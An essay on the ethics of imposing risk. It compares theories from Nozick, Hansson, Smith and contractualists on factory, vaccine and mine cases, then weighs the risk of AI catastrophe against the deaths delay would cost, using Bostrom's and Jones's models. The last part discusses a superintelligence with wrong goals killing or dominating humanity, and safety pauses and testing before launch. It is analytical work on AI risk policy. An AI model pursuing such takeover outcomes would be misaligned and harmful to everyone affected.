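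Few people do exactly the same dangerous things, so most exchanges have to involve different risks and benefits. Hansson therefore allows others to expose a person to a risk if the exposure is part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her ...". He adds that the system can be required to remove or compensate for inequalities that result from disease and disability. Hansson's condition goes further than Fried's pool, which gives everyone the same permission to endanger others but doesn't ensure that everyone gains from it.

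Hansson's proposal accounts for why it is wrong to give one person a 0.9 risk of death to benefit a hundred others, since it is hard to imagine how that person could gain from the arrangement. For smaller risks, the meaning of "advantage" is less clear. Nearly everyone gains from the whole system compared with life without modern technology, so a company could defend almost any hazard as part of the package. But hardly any system would pass if the standard were the best possible arrangement for one particular person. The most sensible comparison is with a similar society that reduces the hazard, moves it or does without it. Hansson's requirement of fairness supports this comparison, but he gives no way to measure fairness.

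### Risk as a departure from normal conditions

In a footnote, Nozick suggested that a limit on risk might seem less arbitrary if it depended on something other than probability, but he knew of no satisfactory theory of this kind. Smith proposes one that keeps a threshold but measures risk by how abnormal the harm would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need.

If the roulette player kills the sleeping stranger, the death needs no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. A particular set of winning lottery numbers doesn't need one either, although it is extremely unlikely. But if a toaster kills a neighbour, people will want to know what was wrong with the wiring, how the fire spread and why nobody raised the alarm.

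Smith ranks possible situations by how normal they are, with the most normal at zero. To measure how abnormal a harm is, Smith takes the rank of the most normal situation in which the act causes the harm and subtracts the rank of the most normal situation in which someone performs the act. For Russian roulette the difference is zero, however many revolvers there are. For making toast it might be seven. On this account, people have a right against acts for which the difference is below a threshold. Smith tentatively connects the right with responsibility, suggesting that someone isn't fully responsible for a death if their act could cause it only through faulty wiring or some other unusual event.

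This gives plausible answers about toast and roulette, and usually about the river. If ordinary variation in the water could expose anyone downstream to a harmful dose, dumping the chemical there infringes a million people's rights, while dumping it in the pond infringes only one person's. But Smith also considers a river behind a high fence, where only trespassers could be exposed. Harm would then need a special explanation, so dumping the chemical might infringe nobody's rights, even if there was still a 63% chance of harming at least one person.

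An official who relied only on this test would choose the river, with one expected victim, over the pond, with a thousandth of one. Smith says people who reject this result should appeal to something other than rights. That reply is reasonable, but it means normalcy can't replace probability in public policy. The theory still needs a threshold, and Smith doesn't say how abnormal a harm must be before people lose their claim against it.

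### Cars and a factory beside a village

Suppose a factory stands beside a village of 1,000 people. Its fumes give each resident a 1-in-100,000 chance every year of developing a fatal cancer. Each year there is also a 1-in-100,000 chance that several safety systems will fail together and the factory will explode, killing everyone in the village. The fumes and the possible explosion each account for 0.01 expected deaths a year.

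| View | Cars | The factory |
|---|---|---|
| Strict right against any risk | Forbidden unless everyone exposed agrees | Forbidden unless every villager agrees |
| Nozick | Allowed, probably with compensation for victims | The fumes are allowed if the people who benefit could pay for the harm; villagers may ban an unusually dangerous process |
| Thomson | Allowed if the reasons for driving are good enough | Allowed if the reasons for running it are good enough |
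| Expected utility | Allowed if the total benefit outweighs the harm | The same, even if the villagers get none of the benefit |
| Double effect | Allowed if the benefit is important enough | The same |
| Hansson | Allowed within a fair system that also benefits people who don't drive | Allowed only if the villagers get a fair share of the benefits |
| Smith | Careful driving infringes no rights | The fumes infringe every villager's rights; the possible explosion may infringe nobody's |

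Nozick discussed a similar factory and thought that residents could ban a dangerous process without compensating the owner, because using it, unlike driving, is not a normal part of life. He admitted that this depends on how the owner's activity is described, since the owner is also earning a living, which nearly everyone does. For ordinary pollution, he suggested that the people who benefit should pay those who suffer from it, as airlines might pay to soundproof houses near an airport.

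Smith gives no verdict on cars or factories, and applying his theory to them produces odd results. The fumes resemble roulette, because a villager could get cancer without anything going wrong at the factory, so they would infringe everyone's rights even if the risk fell from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. An explosion would need a special explanation, so the theory could permit the risk of one even though it might kill the whole village. Regulators do nearly the opposite, accepting small routine emissions and setting strict limits on the risk of disasters. Smith notes that people could also have a right against high probabilities of harm, but that would help here only if 1 in 100,000 counted as high.

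Cars raise a different difficulty. Any particular fatal crash has an explanation, such as ice or a drunk driver, so a careful driver seems to infringe no rights. But in a large country, a year without road deaths would need far more explanation than a year with thousands. If it is normal for somebody to die, Smith's reasoning implies that at least one person's death is a normal result of allowing cars. If everyone faces the same risk, it implies that each person's death is a normal result. A government that allows cars would then infringe everyone's rights, although no careful driver does. Smith could avoid this by saying that the most normal year is one without road deaths, but that is far from what "normal" usually means.

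Hansson's test is more convincing in the factory case because it takes into account what the villagers get in return for the danger. Jobs, lower taxes or a new clinic might make the arrangement fair, especially if the owner also keeps reducing the fumes. If all the profits go elsewhere, the villagers can object even when the total benefit is large. People who neither work at the factory nor use the clinic may still have a complaint, as pedestrians do about cars. Contractualists disagree about whether someone who dies of the fumes can have gained from the arrangement.

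## Contractualism and what can be justified to each person, 1998 to 2025

Some contractualists would judge the factory by what each villager could expect when it opened, and others by what actually happened to each of them. The disagreement goes back to *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), in which the Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out the best-known version of contractualism.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it violates any set of principles that "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement". To find such principles, contractualists compare people's objections one at a time. An objection is unreasonable if every alternative would burden somebody else much more, so contractualists usually favour the principle to which the worst-affected person has the weakest objection.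 People can object only on their own behalf, but their objections need not be about their wellbeing. For example, someone could reject a rule that assigns burdens by race, even if a random draw would place the same burden on somebody else.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) retells Scanlon's most famous example, in which a worker in a television transmitter room is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Colleagues can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, which would upset millions of viewers. A utilitarian would have to leave him there if enough people were watching. Scanlon would stop the broadcast, because no single viewer loses more than fifteen minutes of football. The viewers' combined disappointment may be large, but nobody experiences all of it, while the worker feels all of his pain. For the same reason, Scanlon's test supports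 the belief, which Norcross attacked, that no number of headaches can outweigh a death.

### A complaint against almost everything

Most technologies differ from Scanlon's transmitter room case in that people know somebody will suffer but not who. Scanlon originally judged principles ex post, by how people would actually fare under them, so the eventual victim's complaint counts in full even if nobody can name the victim yet.

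Requiring that a practice be justifiable to each person seems to forbid air travel. Planes occasionally crash or drop parts onto people who never fly, and being killed is far worse than having to take a train. Ashford (2003), in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*, argued that the theory would remain extremely demanding in any achievable state of the world. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, pointed out that the reasoning against air travel also condemns nearly every other useful activity. Few people would volunteer to let others have a new bridge or avoid chicken pox if they knew in advance that they would be the one to die.

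The alternative is to judge principles ex ante, by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. A complaint about a risk of death is then as strong as a complaint about certain death multiplied by the probability of dying. This permits air travel, but Fried thinks it permits too much. If everybody faces similar risks, each person will choose whatever has the best expected results, so contractualism would give roughly the same answers as cost-benefit analysis, which it was meant to replace.

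The two methods give different verdicts when some people bear the risk and others would be harmed by removing it. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) discusses a case that Sophia Reibetanz Moreau devised in 1998. A hundred labourers are about to work in a field that contains one unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. A villager could clear the mine but would catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Each labourer has a 1% chance of being injured, so each has a complaint only a tenth as strong as the villager's. Ex ante contractualism therefore permits the villager to leave the mine in place, even though one labourer is certain to suffer the much worse harm. Refusing to add up complaints protected the worker in the transmitter room, but here it works against the labourers because the risk is spread among them.

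### A million children and three vaccines

The leading defence of the ex ante version is Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). In its main example, a virus will kill a million children unless officials produce one of several vaccines. The figures below follow Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), which scores death as 0, a healthy life as 10 and life with one paralysed leg as 8.

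| | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | Each child has a separate 0.1% chance of dying and otherwise stays healthy | 999,000 children stay healthy; 1,000 known children die |
| Expected deaths | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One child's prospects | 8 | 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 | 10 for most, 0 for the 1,000 |
| Strongest complaint ex ante | Certain paralysis of a leg | A 0.1% risk of death | Certain death |
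| Strongest complaint ex post | Paralysis of a leg | Death | Death |

Under the ex ante version, Vaccine 2 ranks first, Vaccine 1 second and Vaccine 3 last. Under the ex post version, Vaccine 1 ranks first and there is little difference between the other two, since children die with either one. Simply adding up wellbeing gives 9.99 million each for Vaccines 2 and 3, and 8 million for Vaccine 1.

The score of 8 is only an illustration. Taken literally, it would mean accepting up to a 20% risk of a child's death to prevent a paralysed leg, which few parents would do. But the argument holds even if the loss is much smaller, because Vaccine 2 offers better prospects as long as a paralysed leg lowers the score by more than 0.01.

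Frick supports the choice by imagining one child, Clara. A guardian who cared only about her would choose Vaccine 2 and, if Clara died, could truthfully say that it had been the best choice for her. The same is true of every other child, so officials can justify the choice to each of them this way. Defenders of the ex post version reply that Clara alone would probably survive, whereas with a million children it is practically certain that somebody will die. Frick answers that the other children's risks shouldn't strengthen Clara's complaint, since that would be another way of adding up different people's harms. This is convincing when all the children face the same odds and gain from the same vaccine.

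Good prospects for each person can't be enough to justify a policy, though. Scanlon worried about a rule that picked a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments. If the research helped everybody, the rule might improve each person's prospects before the draw. Frick therefore requires every stage of a policy to be justifiable to each person at the time. The experiments fail this test when researchers have to force a known, unwilling person to take part, whereas a vaccination programme like Vaccine 2 doesn't have to reach such a stage.

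This requirement also distinguishes cars from Calabresi's evil deity. A student might find the gift worth a 1-in-300,000 risk, but after the draw the deity kills a thousand people who have already been chosen, and drivers never have to do anything like that. Scanlon came round to the ex ante view in 2013 and credited an early version of Frick's paper.

### Victims who exist but cannot be found

Rüger objects to the ex ante version with a variant of Vaccine 3. Doctors have tested all the children and know that the vaccine will fail exactly 1,000 of them because of their genes, but a computer fault has destroyed the list of names. As far as anyone can tell, each child now has a 99.9% chance of surviving, so the ex ante version allows the vaccine. If a technician recovers the list, the ex ante version forbids it again. Rüger sees no reason why a computer fault should matter so much, since the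 same children would die either way.

In a second example, a villain puts 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of them made of extra-heavy glass, and demands a choice. He will shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose glass will stop the bullets but crack, permanently disfiguring the hostages and leaving them at 9.5 out of 10. If nobody chooses, he will kill everyone. When the boxes are transparent, contractualists must protect the person in the ordinary box, because death is far worse than disfigurement.

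Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither the hostages nor the person choosing knows who is in which. Each hostage's prospects are:

- if the villain shoots at the 25 heavy boxes, (1 ÷ 26 × 10) + (25 ÷ 26 × 9.5) = 9.52;
- if he shoots at the ordinary box, 25 ÷ 26 × 10 = 9.62.

The ex ante version therefore lets him kill the person in the ordinary box if there are more than 20 hostages behind heavy glass, but not if there are fewer than 20. Rüger objects that making the answer depend on the number of hostages is the kind of adding up that contractualism was supposed to prevent, because no hostage's disfigurement gets worse when there are more of them.

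A defender can accept this result. Every hostage would ask for the shot at the ordinary box, and it is hard to see whom a decision-maker would respect by refusing all 26 of them. The more serious problem is that ignorance can make an act permissible, which gives a company a reason not to find out whom its product will kill. Frick partly deals with this by excusing ignorance only when learning more would cost an unreasonable amount, so a company that skipped a cheap test couldn't appeal to its customers' average risk. Broome's objection raised the same problem for roads, when officials could easily discover who lives beside the dangerous junction.

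Steuwer would go further and ignore what anyone knows. On this view, the relevant distinction is between victims whose fate is already settled, like the children with the fatal gene, and victims whose fate still depends on real chance. Those whose fate is settled can each complain of certain death, even if nobody can identify them. If a doctor must give two unconscious patients the same treatment, knowing that it will help one and harm the other, the doctor should recognise that their interests conflict, even without knowing which patient will be harmed.

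That describes the doctor's problem well, but it is hard to apply to real technologies. Researchers may not know whether a rare reaction to a drug comes from chance or from an undiscovered gene. If it comes from a gene, a drug that improves every patient's known odds would count as certain to kill some of them.

### Counting both the risk and the harm

Suikkanen tries to combine the two versions. People would judge a principle by how it turned out for them, but could complain about the risks they had lived under as well as the harms they suffered. For example, someone who survives a stranger's game of Russian roulette can object to the danger, and someone who dies can object to both the danger and the death.

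With Vaccine 1, every child can complain about a paralysed leg and having faced a 100% risk of it. With Vaccine 2, a child who dies can complain about death and having faced a 0.1% risk of it. Suikkanen argues that the first pair of complaints can be stronger than the second, so this version also supports Vaccine 2.

On the ten-point scale, a paralysed leg costs 2 points and death costs 10. The expected harm is 2 points with Vaccine 1 and 0.01 with Vaccine 2. If a complaint about risk counts *k* times the expected harm, Vaccine 2 wins only when

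2 + 2*k* > 10 + 0.01*k*,

so *k* must be slightly more than 4. A risk would have to count over four times as much as the harm it can be expected to cause, on top of any harm that actually occurs. It is also odd to count a paralysed leg once as a harm and again as the certainty of that harm. Suikkanen accepts that different weights produce different answers, and presents this as an advantage because some set of weights will match whatever the right answers are. But a theory that can match any answer gives little help to someone who doesn't already know which is right.

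### One trapped miner and a million others

The ex ante version faces a different difficulty when the victim is already known. In another of Frick's examples, a miner is trapped underground and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 other miners, cutting each one's risk of dying in an accident from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives on average. The ex ante version favors the rescue because the trapped miner faces almost certain death, while nobody else has more than two percentage points of risk at stake. It would still favor the rescue if there were a million other miners, even though the safety work would then save an average of 20,000 lives.

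Frick concedes that this goes too far and adopts a pluralist view, in which justifiability to each person is one of several things that make an act right, and a large enough loss of life can override it. Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could equally appeal to total wellbeing when they want to choose Vaccine 2. If contractualists turn to another theory whenever their own gives the wrong answer, their own may not be contributing much. In the case of the glass boxes, total wellbeing would also favour killing the one hostage.

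Defenders of both versions can use this reply, but defenders of the ex post version need it far more often, because their view makes most of modern life open to objection. Stephen John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, is similarly modest about the ex ante version. He concludes that it may not supply a complete ethics of risk, but that any complete one has to take account of the considerations it identifies.

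Suikkanen hopes to avoid pluralism by giving the trapped miner the extra complaint that people broke their assurance to help. This would justify the rescue when only two other lives are at stake. If a million miners are in danger, each future victim could complain of living under a rule that neglects safety no matter how many people die. But each miner's extra risk is two percentage points whether there are a hundred miners or a million. Suikkanen gets a different answer only by imagining that society applies the rule to many similar decisions, so that the risks to each person accumulate.

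Another reason to favour the trapped miner is that he certainly exists. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, imagines someone who must either fire a six-chamber revolver holding one bullet at a person, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. Each option has a one-in-six chance of killing someone. Zameska, who works within the ex post version of contractualism, would destroy the box. Contractualists owe justification to actual people, and if the box is empty, firing the gun endangers a real person without protecting anyone.

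But if the box is full, the person inside is just as real as the one facing the gun. The argument also seems to imply that we should destroy a box with a one-in-six chance of containing a hundred people, which raises the expected deaths to almost 17. Zameska replies that contractualism has trouble with large numbers anyway. Even if the argument works, it gives only a limited reason to put identified victims first, because in a country with thousands of road deaths every year, nobody can seriously doubt that next year's victims will be actual people.

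### When everybody shares the same fate

Steuwer also shows that the ex post version can be surprisingly lenient towards disasters. Suppose a government can stop a deadly pathogen either by causing one known man in Florida to lose a leg or by endangering the 40 million people of California. The danger might take one of two forms:

| | Roulette wheel | Gas |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | The wheel picks one Californian at random, who dies | A 1-in-40-million chance that every Californian dies |
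| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Each Californian's risk | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million |
| Chance that somebody dies | 100% | 1 in 40 million |

The ex ante version permits either danger to save the man's leg, because each Californian's risk is tiny. The ex post version rules out the wheel, since somebody is certain to die. With the gas, even the unluckiest Californian has only a 1-in-40-million chance of dying. When a harm may never happen, contractualists must discount complaints by how unlikely it is, so they have to allow the gas.

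The same reasoning would reject the invention certain to kill 1,000 people but accept the one with a 1-in-8-million chance of killing all eight billion, although the expected deaths are equal. Steuwer uses the gas to show that ex post contractualists can't always treat equal expected losses alike. Scanlon's test would also let a Californian object to losing children, friends and neighbours. That objection would still be weak at odds of 1 in 40 million but very strong at 1 in 100.

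### Paying the people who are hurt

Compensation can make the ex post version less restrictive. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm when part of a plane falls on him. Ten million people are in Jeb's position, each with a lifetime risk of one in a million. If $500,000 fully compensates for the injury and every victim receives it, nobody has a complaint strong enough to rule out air travel.

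Jeb's claim to this money is harder to justify under the ex ante version. Airlines could pay $500,000 to each of the ten people they expect to injure, or give all ten million people 50 cents in advance. Either plan costs about $5 million and is worth 50 cents to each person beforehand. Paying everyone a dollar in advance would give each person better prospects than compensating the injured. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb after the accident that he has already had his dollar.

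Risk-averse people would prefer the larger payment after an injury, but because the risk is so small, a little more money in advance might change their minds. Defenders of the ex ante version can also say that everyone has a duty to help an injured person when they can do so with little sacrifice. Endörfer replies that if this duty covers only a trip to hospital, the ex ante version is still callous. If the duty is worth $500,000, he argues, the ex post version would also allow flying and would no longer look too strict.

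The second half of that reply works only for injuries that money can compensate for. If the falling part kills Jeb, no payment can compensate him, and the ex post version still forbids flying while the ex ante version allows it. A generous duty to help therefore seems the best answer for ex ante contractualists, although they must then admit that they owe people more than good prospects.

In both versions, some acts remain wrong even with compensation. Nobody may shoot at strangers' legs and pay them afterwards, because people can reject being treated that way even if they end up no worse off.

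Endörfer also argues that the ex post version can allow some deaths. If letting ambulances speed kills one person but saves two, each person's loss is equally serious, so saving the larger number can be justified. The same reasoning would justify a vaccine that prevents many more deaths than it causes, or driverless cars if they reduce road deaths. It doesn't justify deaths for the sake of convenience. Endörfer accepts that perhaps planes shouldn't fly over homes and governments shouldn't set speed limits that are almost certain to kill someone.

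That is very demanding, since somebody will die on the roads even under a low national speed limit. Endörfer softens this requirement by excluding deaths that nobody can foresee, and treats a death as foreseeable when the expected number reaches about one. But then whether an activity is permitted depends on how people divide it up. A hundred airports with 0.1 expected deaths each might pass separately, while the network they form, with ten expected deaths, would fail.

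### What the factory must offer the village

The ex ante version is the better guide to most technologies, because the ex post version forbids so much that nearly everyone has reason to want. For example, the factory's fumes and possible explosion give each of 1,000 villagers a 1-in-50,000 chance of dying each year, or about 1 in 1,000 over 50 years, the same as Vaccine 2. If the factory's benefits outweigh that risk for each villager, the owner can justify the factory to all of them, including any who later die.

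Some villagers may get nothing from the factory. To justify it to them, the owner has to show that somebody else would lose more without it than they lose by living near it. A benefit to the village as a whole isn't enough. This is easy to show, perhaps too easy, because a 1-in-1,000 risk of death counts as a loss of only 0.01 on the ten-point scale, and a worker could easily lose more than that by losing a job. As with the labourers and the mine, it makes no difference that the factory will kill one villager on average.

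Two further conditions help protect these villagers. Yunmeng Cai, whom Endörfer cites, argues that people can reasonably reject a risk if a safer method would bring a similar benefit, so the owner must install affordable filters. Rahul Kumar, another contractualist, would also require the owner to take proper care and compensate anyone the factory harms.

Suppose a medical test shows that the fumes will certainly kill one particular woman if she stays. She no longer faces the same risk that everyone else accepted, and her neighbours' jobs give her no reason to accept death. The owner would have to remove the danger or help her to move. If neither were possible, the factory could stay open only if closing it would cause someone else a loss comparable to her death, for example if it made a medicine that other people needed to survive.

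## Weighing AI catastrophe against the deaths that delay would cost, 2003 to 2026

A superintelligence might save people who would otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease, so each year of delay could mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. But building a superintelligence too early might kill everyone. People have been weighing these losses against each other since 2003, and their answers range from waiting millions of years to starting now.

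### Speed and safety before 2026

Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" calculated that the galaxies near ours could support so many people that every second's delay in settling them loses at least 100 trillion possible lives. Bostrom still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so settling them ten million years late would waste less than 1% of their potential, while extinction would waste all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of more than ten million years.

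That argument rests on an impersonal view, since nearly all the lives in it belong to people who may never exist. Bostrom noted that speed matters more on a person-affecting view, because people alive today can benefit from a technology only if they live to see it.

In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm a16z backs AI companies, published a manifesto claiming that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and that deaths the missing AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". The first claim is plausible for AI that finds drugs or reads medical scans. The second is wrong about most people who want to slow AI down, since they don't aim at anyone's death and many of them hope to prevent deaths. A government that blocked a finished and safe cure would bear serious responsibility for the resulting deaths. But nobody has finished a superintelligence or shown that one would be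 safe, and Andreessen's claim leaves out the people a superintelligence might kill.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones included both sides in a 2024 paper, "The A.I. Dilemma". In the simplest version of his model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can switch the AI off at any time, which ends both the growth and the danger. It should keep the AI running as long as

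value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction.

The right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. Jones initially put the left-hand side at about 6, meaning that people value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because extra spending benefits them less and they have more to lose by dying.

How long to run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount to their wellbeing, the ratio reaches 10 after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, which economists consider at least as realistic, the ratio reaches 10 after only four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%.

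Jones's model can't determine how much risk to take for greater wealth, but it does show that rich societies may have little reason to take that risk. But Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk in the model rises greatly if AI also reduces mortality.

### The surgery and the 97% limit

Bostrom's 2026 paper treats longer life as the main benefit of transformative AI. He compares developing it to bypass surgery for a patient with heart disease who can expect to live several more months without the operation. The patient's risk of dying on any particular day is small, but it adds up. The operation might kill the patient at once or give them many healthy years. Bostrom thinks comparing AI development to Russian roulette is misleading because a player can refuse and go home unharmed, whereas humanity, like the patient, has no safe option.

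In the paper, Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. He assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, roughly world life expectancy minus the median age, and that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old with it. About 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year in rich countries, and at that constant rate people would live another 1,400 years on average.

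If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases average remaining life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so *x* can be as high as 97%. The same method gave Bernoulli a limit of 10.6% for inoculation. Bostrom's limit is so much higher because his patients stand to gain 35 times their remaining lives, while Bernoulli's gained about an eighth.

The limit depends heavily on that gain. Suppose superintelligence cured many diseases but didn't stop ageing, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40. The condition would then be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. At that risk, an immediate launch would lengthen the average life only if success gave people more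 than 80 further years. Better treatments for cancer and heart disease would not add that much, so anyone who accepts Irving's estimate and still wants to go ahead has to expect superintelligence to greatly slow or stop ageing.

Bostrom also considers that life after the launch might be better, as well as longer. If it became twice as good, the limit in the 60-year case would rise from 33% to 67%. But he assumes that life has positive value in every future where people survive. He points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, and treats this as a reason to tolerate a higher risk of such goals. Survivors might live under permanent tyranny or in conditions worse than death, however, and either possibility would lower the limit.

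Bostrom's 97% figure answers people who say that no superintelligence could ever be worth a substantial risk to those now alive. He doesn't recommend accepting a risk that high, and hardly anyone has to choose between launching now and never launching. A patient who would accept a dangerous operation over none might still wait a year for a better surgeon.

### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. Let *p* be the current risk that a launch kills everyone, *m* the share of people who die each year, and *d* the amount by which a year of safety work reduces the risk.

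Someone alive today has a 1 − *p* chance of benefiting from an immediate launch. After a year's wait, that person has to have survived the year and then has to survive a safer launch, so the chance is (1 − *m*) × (1 − *p* + *d*). For small values of *m* and *d*, the second chance is higher when

*d* > *m* × (1 − *p*).

Bostrom sets *m* at 2.5%. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if that year's work lowers the risk by more than 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points, to below 18%.

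This simple rule leaves out the ordinary life that people enjoy while they wait. Bostrom's full model includes it, but one year is so little beside 1,400 that the required fall only drops from 2 points to 1.93. The full model also assumes that safety work removes a constant proportion of the remaining risk each year. If *r* is the continuous rate at which it does so and *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, people should wait until the risk has fallen to

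(*m* − *m*₁) ÷ (*m* + *r*).

This formula gives the following waiting times:

| Risk of an immediate launch | Safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| **Risk at which waiting stops paying** | **69%** | **19%** | **3%** | **1%** |

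The longest waits come when safety work moves at a moderate pace or when the initial risk is extremely high. If the work is very fast, people soon get most of the benefit and have little reason to keep waiting, while if it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths during the delay.

The bottom row is harder to accept than the waiting times. If researchers could remove only 1% of the remaining risk each year, the best policy in this model would be to launch with a 69% chance of killing everyone. This follows from the assumptions, because another year's work would cut the risk by only 0.7 percentage points while 2.5% of people died. Anyone who finds this result absurd has a reason to doubt that average remaining years of life measure everything at stake.

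At a risk of 20%, Bostrom's later model makes one percentage point of safety worth about half a year's delay, compared with ten million years in his 2003 paper. The two papers don't contradict each other, since they count different people. Someone who takes the impersonal view can use nearly the same waiting rule, with *m* as the yearly chance that humanity destroys itself in some other way. If this chance were 0.1%, waiting would be worthwhile whenever the risk from AI fell by more than 0.08 percentage points a year. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that balances the risks in a similar way.

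### The death rate in the model

Bostrom's 2.5% is the constant annual death rate that would leave people an average of 40 years to live. He explains in the appendix to his paper that the model keeps this rate fixed until the launch. Real death rates aren't constant, because most people now alive are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now.

The paper's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of a world population of 8.2 billion. At the model's rate of 2.5%, 205 million people would die in the first year. The model therefore puts deaths in the first year of a pause at more than three times what they would be.

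With a death rate of 0.8% and a 20% risk of catastrophe, a pause is worthwhile under the rule if it lowers the risk by only about 0.6 percentage points a year, or slightly less after counting the ordinary life that people enjoy during the pause. A one-year pause that cut the risk from 20% to 19% would therefore be worthwhile, but not at Bostrom's death rate.

The best waiting time can change even more. If the initial risk is 20% and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the table gives a wait of eight months. With realistic death rates that rise slowly as today's population ages, the same reasoning gives roughly ten years.

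The constant rate is less misleading about very long delays, because nearly everyone now alive will die within a century under either assumption. But it exaggerates the harm of waiting most over the next few years, the period people usually argue about. Bostrom's conclusion that delays should generally be modest therefore has weaker support than his tables suggest, even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

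### Discounting and caution

Few people care as much about a year of life in the thirtieth century as about next year. Bostrom therefore applies a discount rate, usually 3%, which makes each later year count for slightly less than the one before. After discounting, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 and 40 expected years are worth about 18, so the longer life expectancy is worth less than twice the one people already have. Discounting addresses d'Alembert's complaint that Bernoulli had counted distant years at full value.

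Bostrom also considers risk aversion. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, even though it wouldn't change their average lifespan. To represent this, he uses estimates from health economics to raise the length of life to the power of 0.74, so doubling a life makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable.

The next table applies these adjustments to the choice between launching now and never launching:

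| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk if people gain 1,400 years | If they gain 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 33% |
| Risk aversion | 93% | 26% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 15% |
| Discounting and risk aversion | 35% | 11% |
| Both, with life twice as good after the launch | 61% | 47% |

The years in the headings are the total that people could expect to live after a successful launch, compared with 40 without one. In the 1,400-year case, discounting lowers the limit far more than risk aversion does. With a 3% discount rate and no improvement in the quality of life, a 50% risk would be too high even for 1,400 years of life. Whether people should discount their own future like this is debatable, since a 30-year-old who disregards the health they will have at 60 usually seems short-sighted. But for someone who doesn't discount at all, the possibility of living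 in the year 3000 has to dominate the decision.

These adjustments make less difference to the best time to launch. In the case where the best wait was eight months, a 3% discount rate lengthens it to 2.6 years. Bostrom finds that risk aversion also lengthens waits without changing the overall pattern. If life after the launch would be much better, discounting can instead favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the improvement sooner.

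A better future also has only a limited effect on how long people should wait. Even if life after a successful launch were infinitely good, they should still wait when the risk is high and falling quickly, because launching too soon could deprive them of that life. With a 3% discount rate and safety work that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, they should wait as long as the risk is above 34%.

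Bostrom's version of risk aversion is fairly mild. D'Alembert's lottery offers an even chance of immediate death or another 100 years of life. Someone with 40 years left who followed Bostrom's formula would only narrowly refuse it, and would accept if the prize were 103 years. Many people would surely want much more than that. The formula also comes from choices about ordinary lifespans, which provide little evidence of how much people would value their second or tenth century.

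Some people think that about 70 years make a full life and that further years add little. Bostrom replies that long lives seem unappealing mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so. Bostrom accepts that an old person might prefer a later launch for the grandchildren's sake.

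### Moving fast and then pausing

Safety research may progress unevenly. Before a superintelligence is ready, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will work on stronger ones. Once they have the superintelligence but haven't released it, they can examine it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year. Progress would then slow because researchers would have solved the easier problems.

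If safety research is most productive just before launch, that is the best time to pause. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the ideal pause lasts between a few months and a few years. In many of them, it's also best to speed up the earlier stage, so that researchers reach the productive period sooner and fewer people die before the launch.

A late pause would also allow tests. In Bostrom's model of testing, the finished system's initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Researchers run a new test each time they cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that the system fails the test equals its true risk at that moment.

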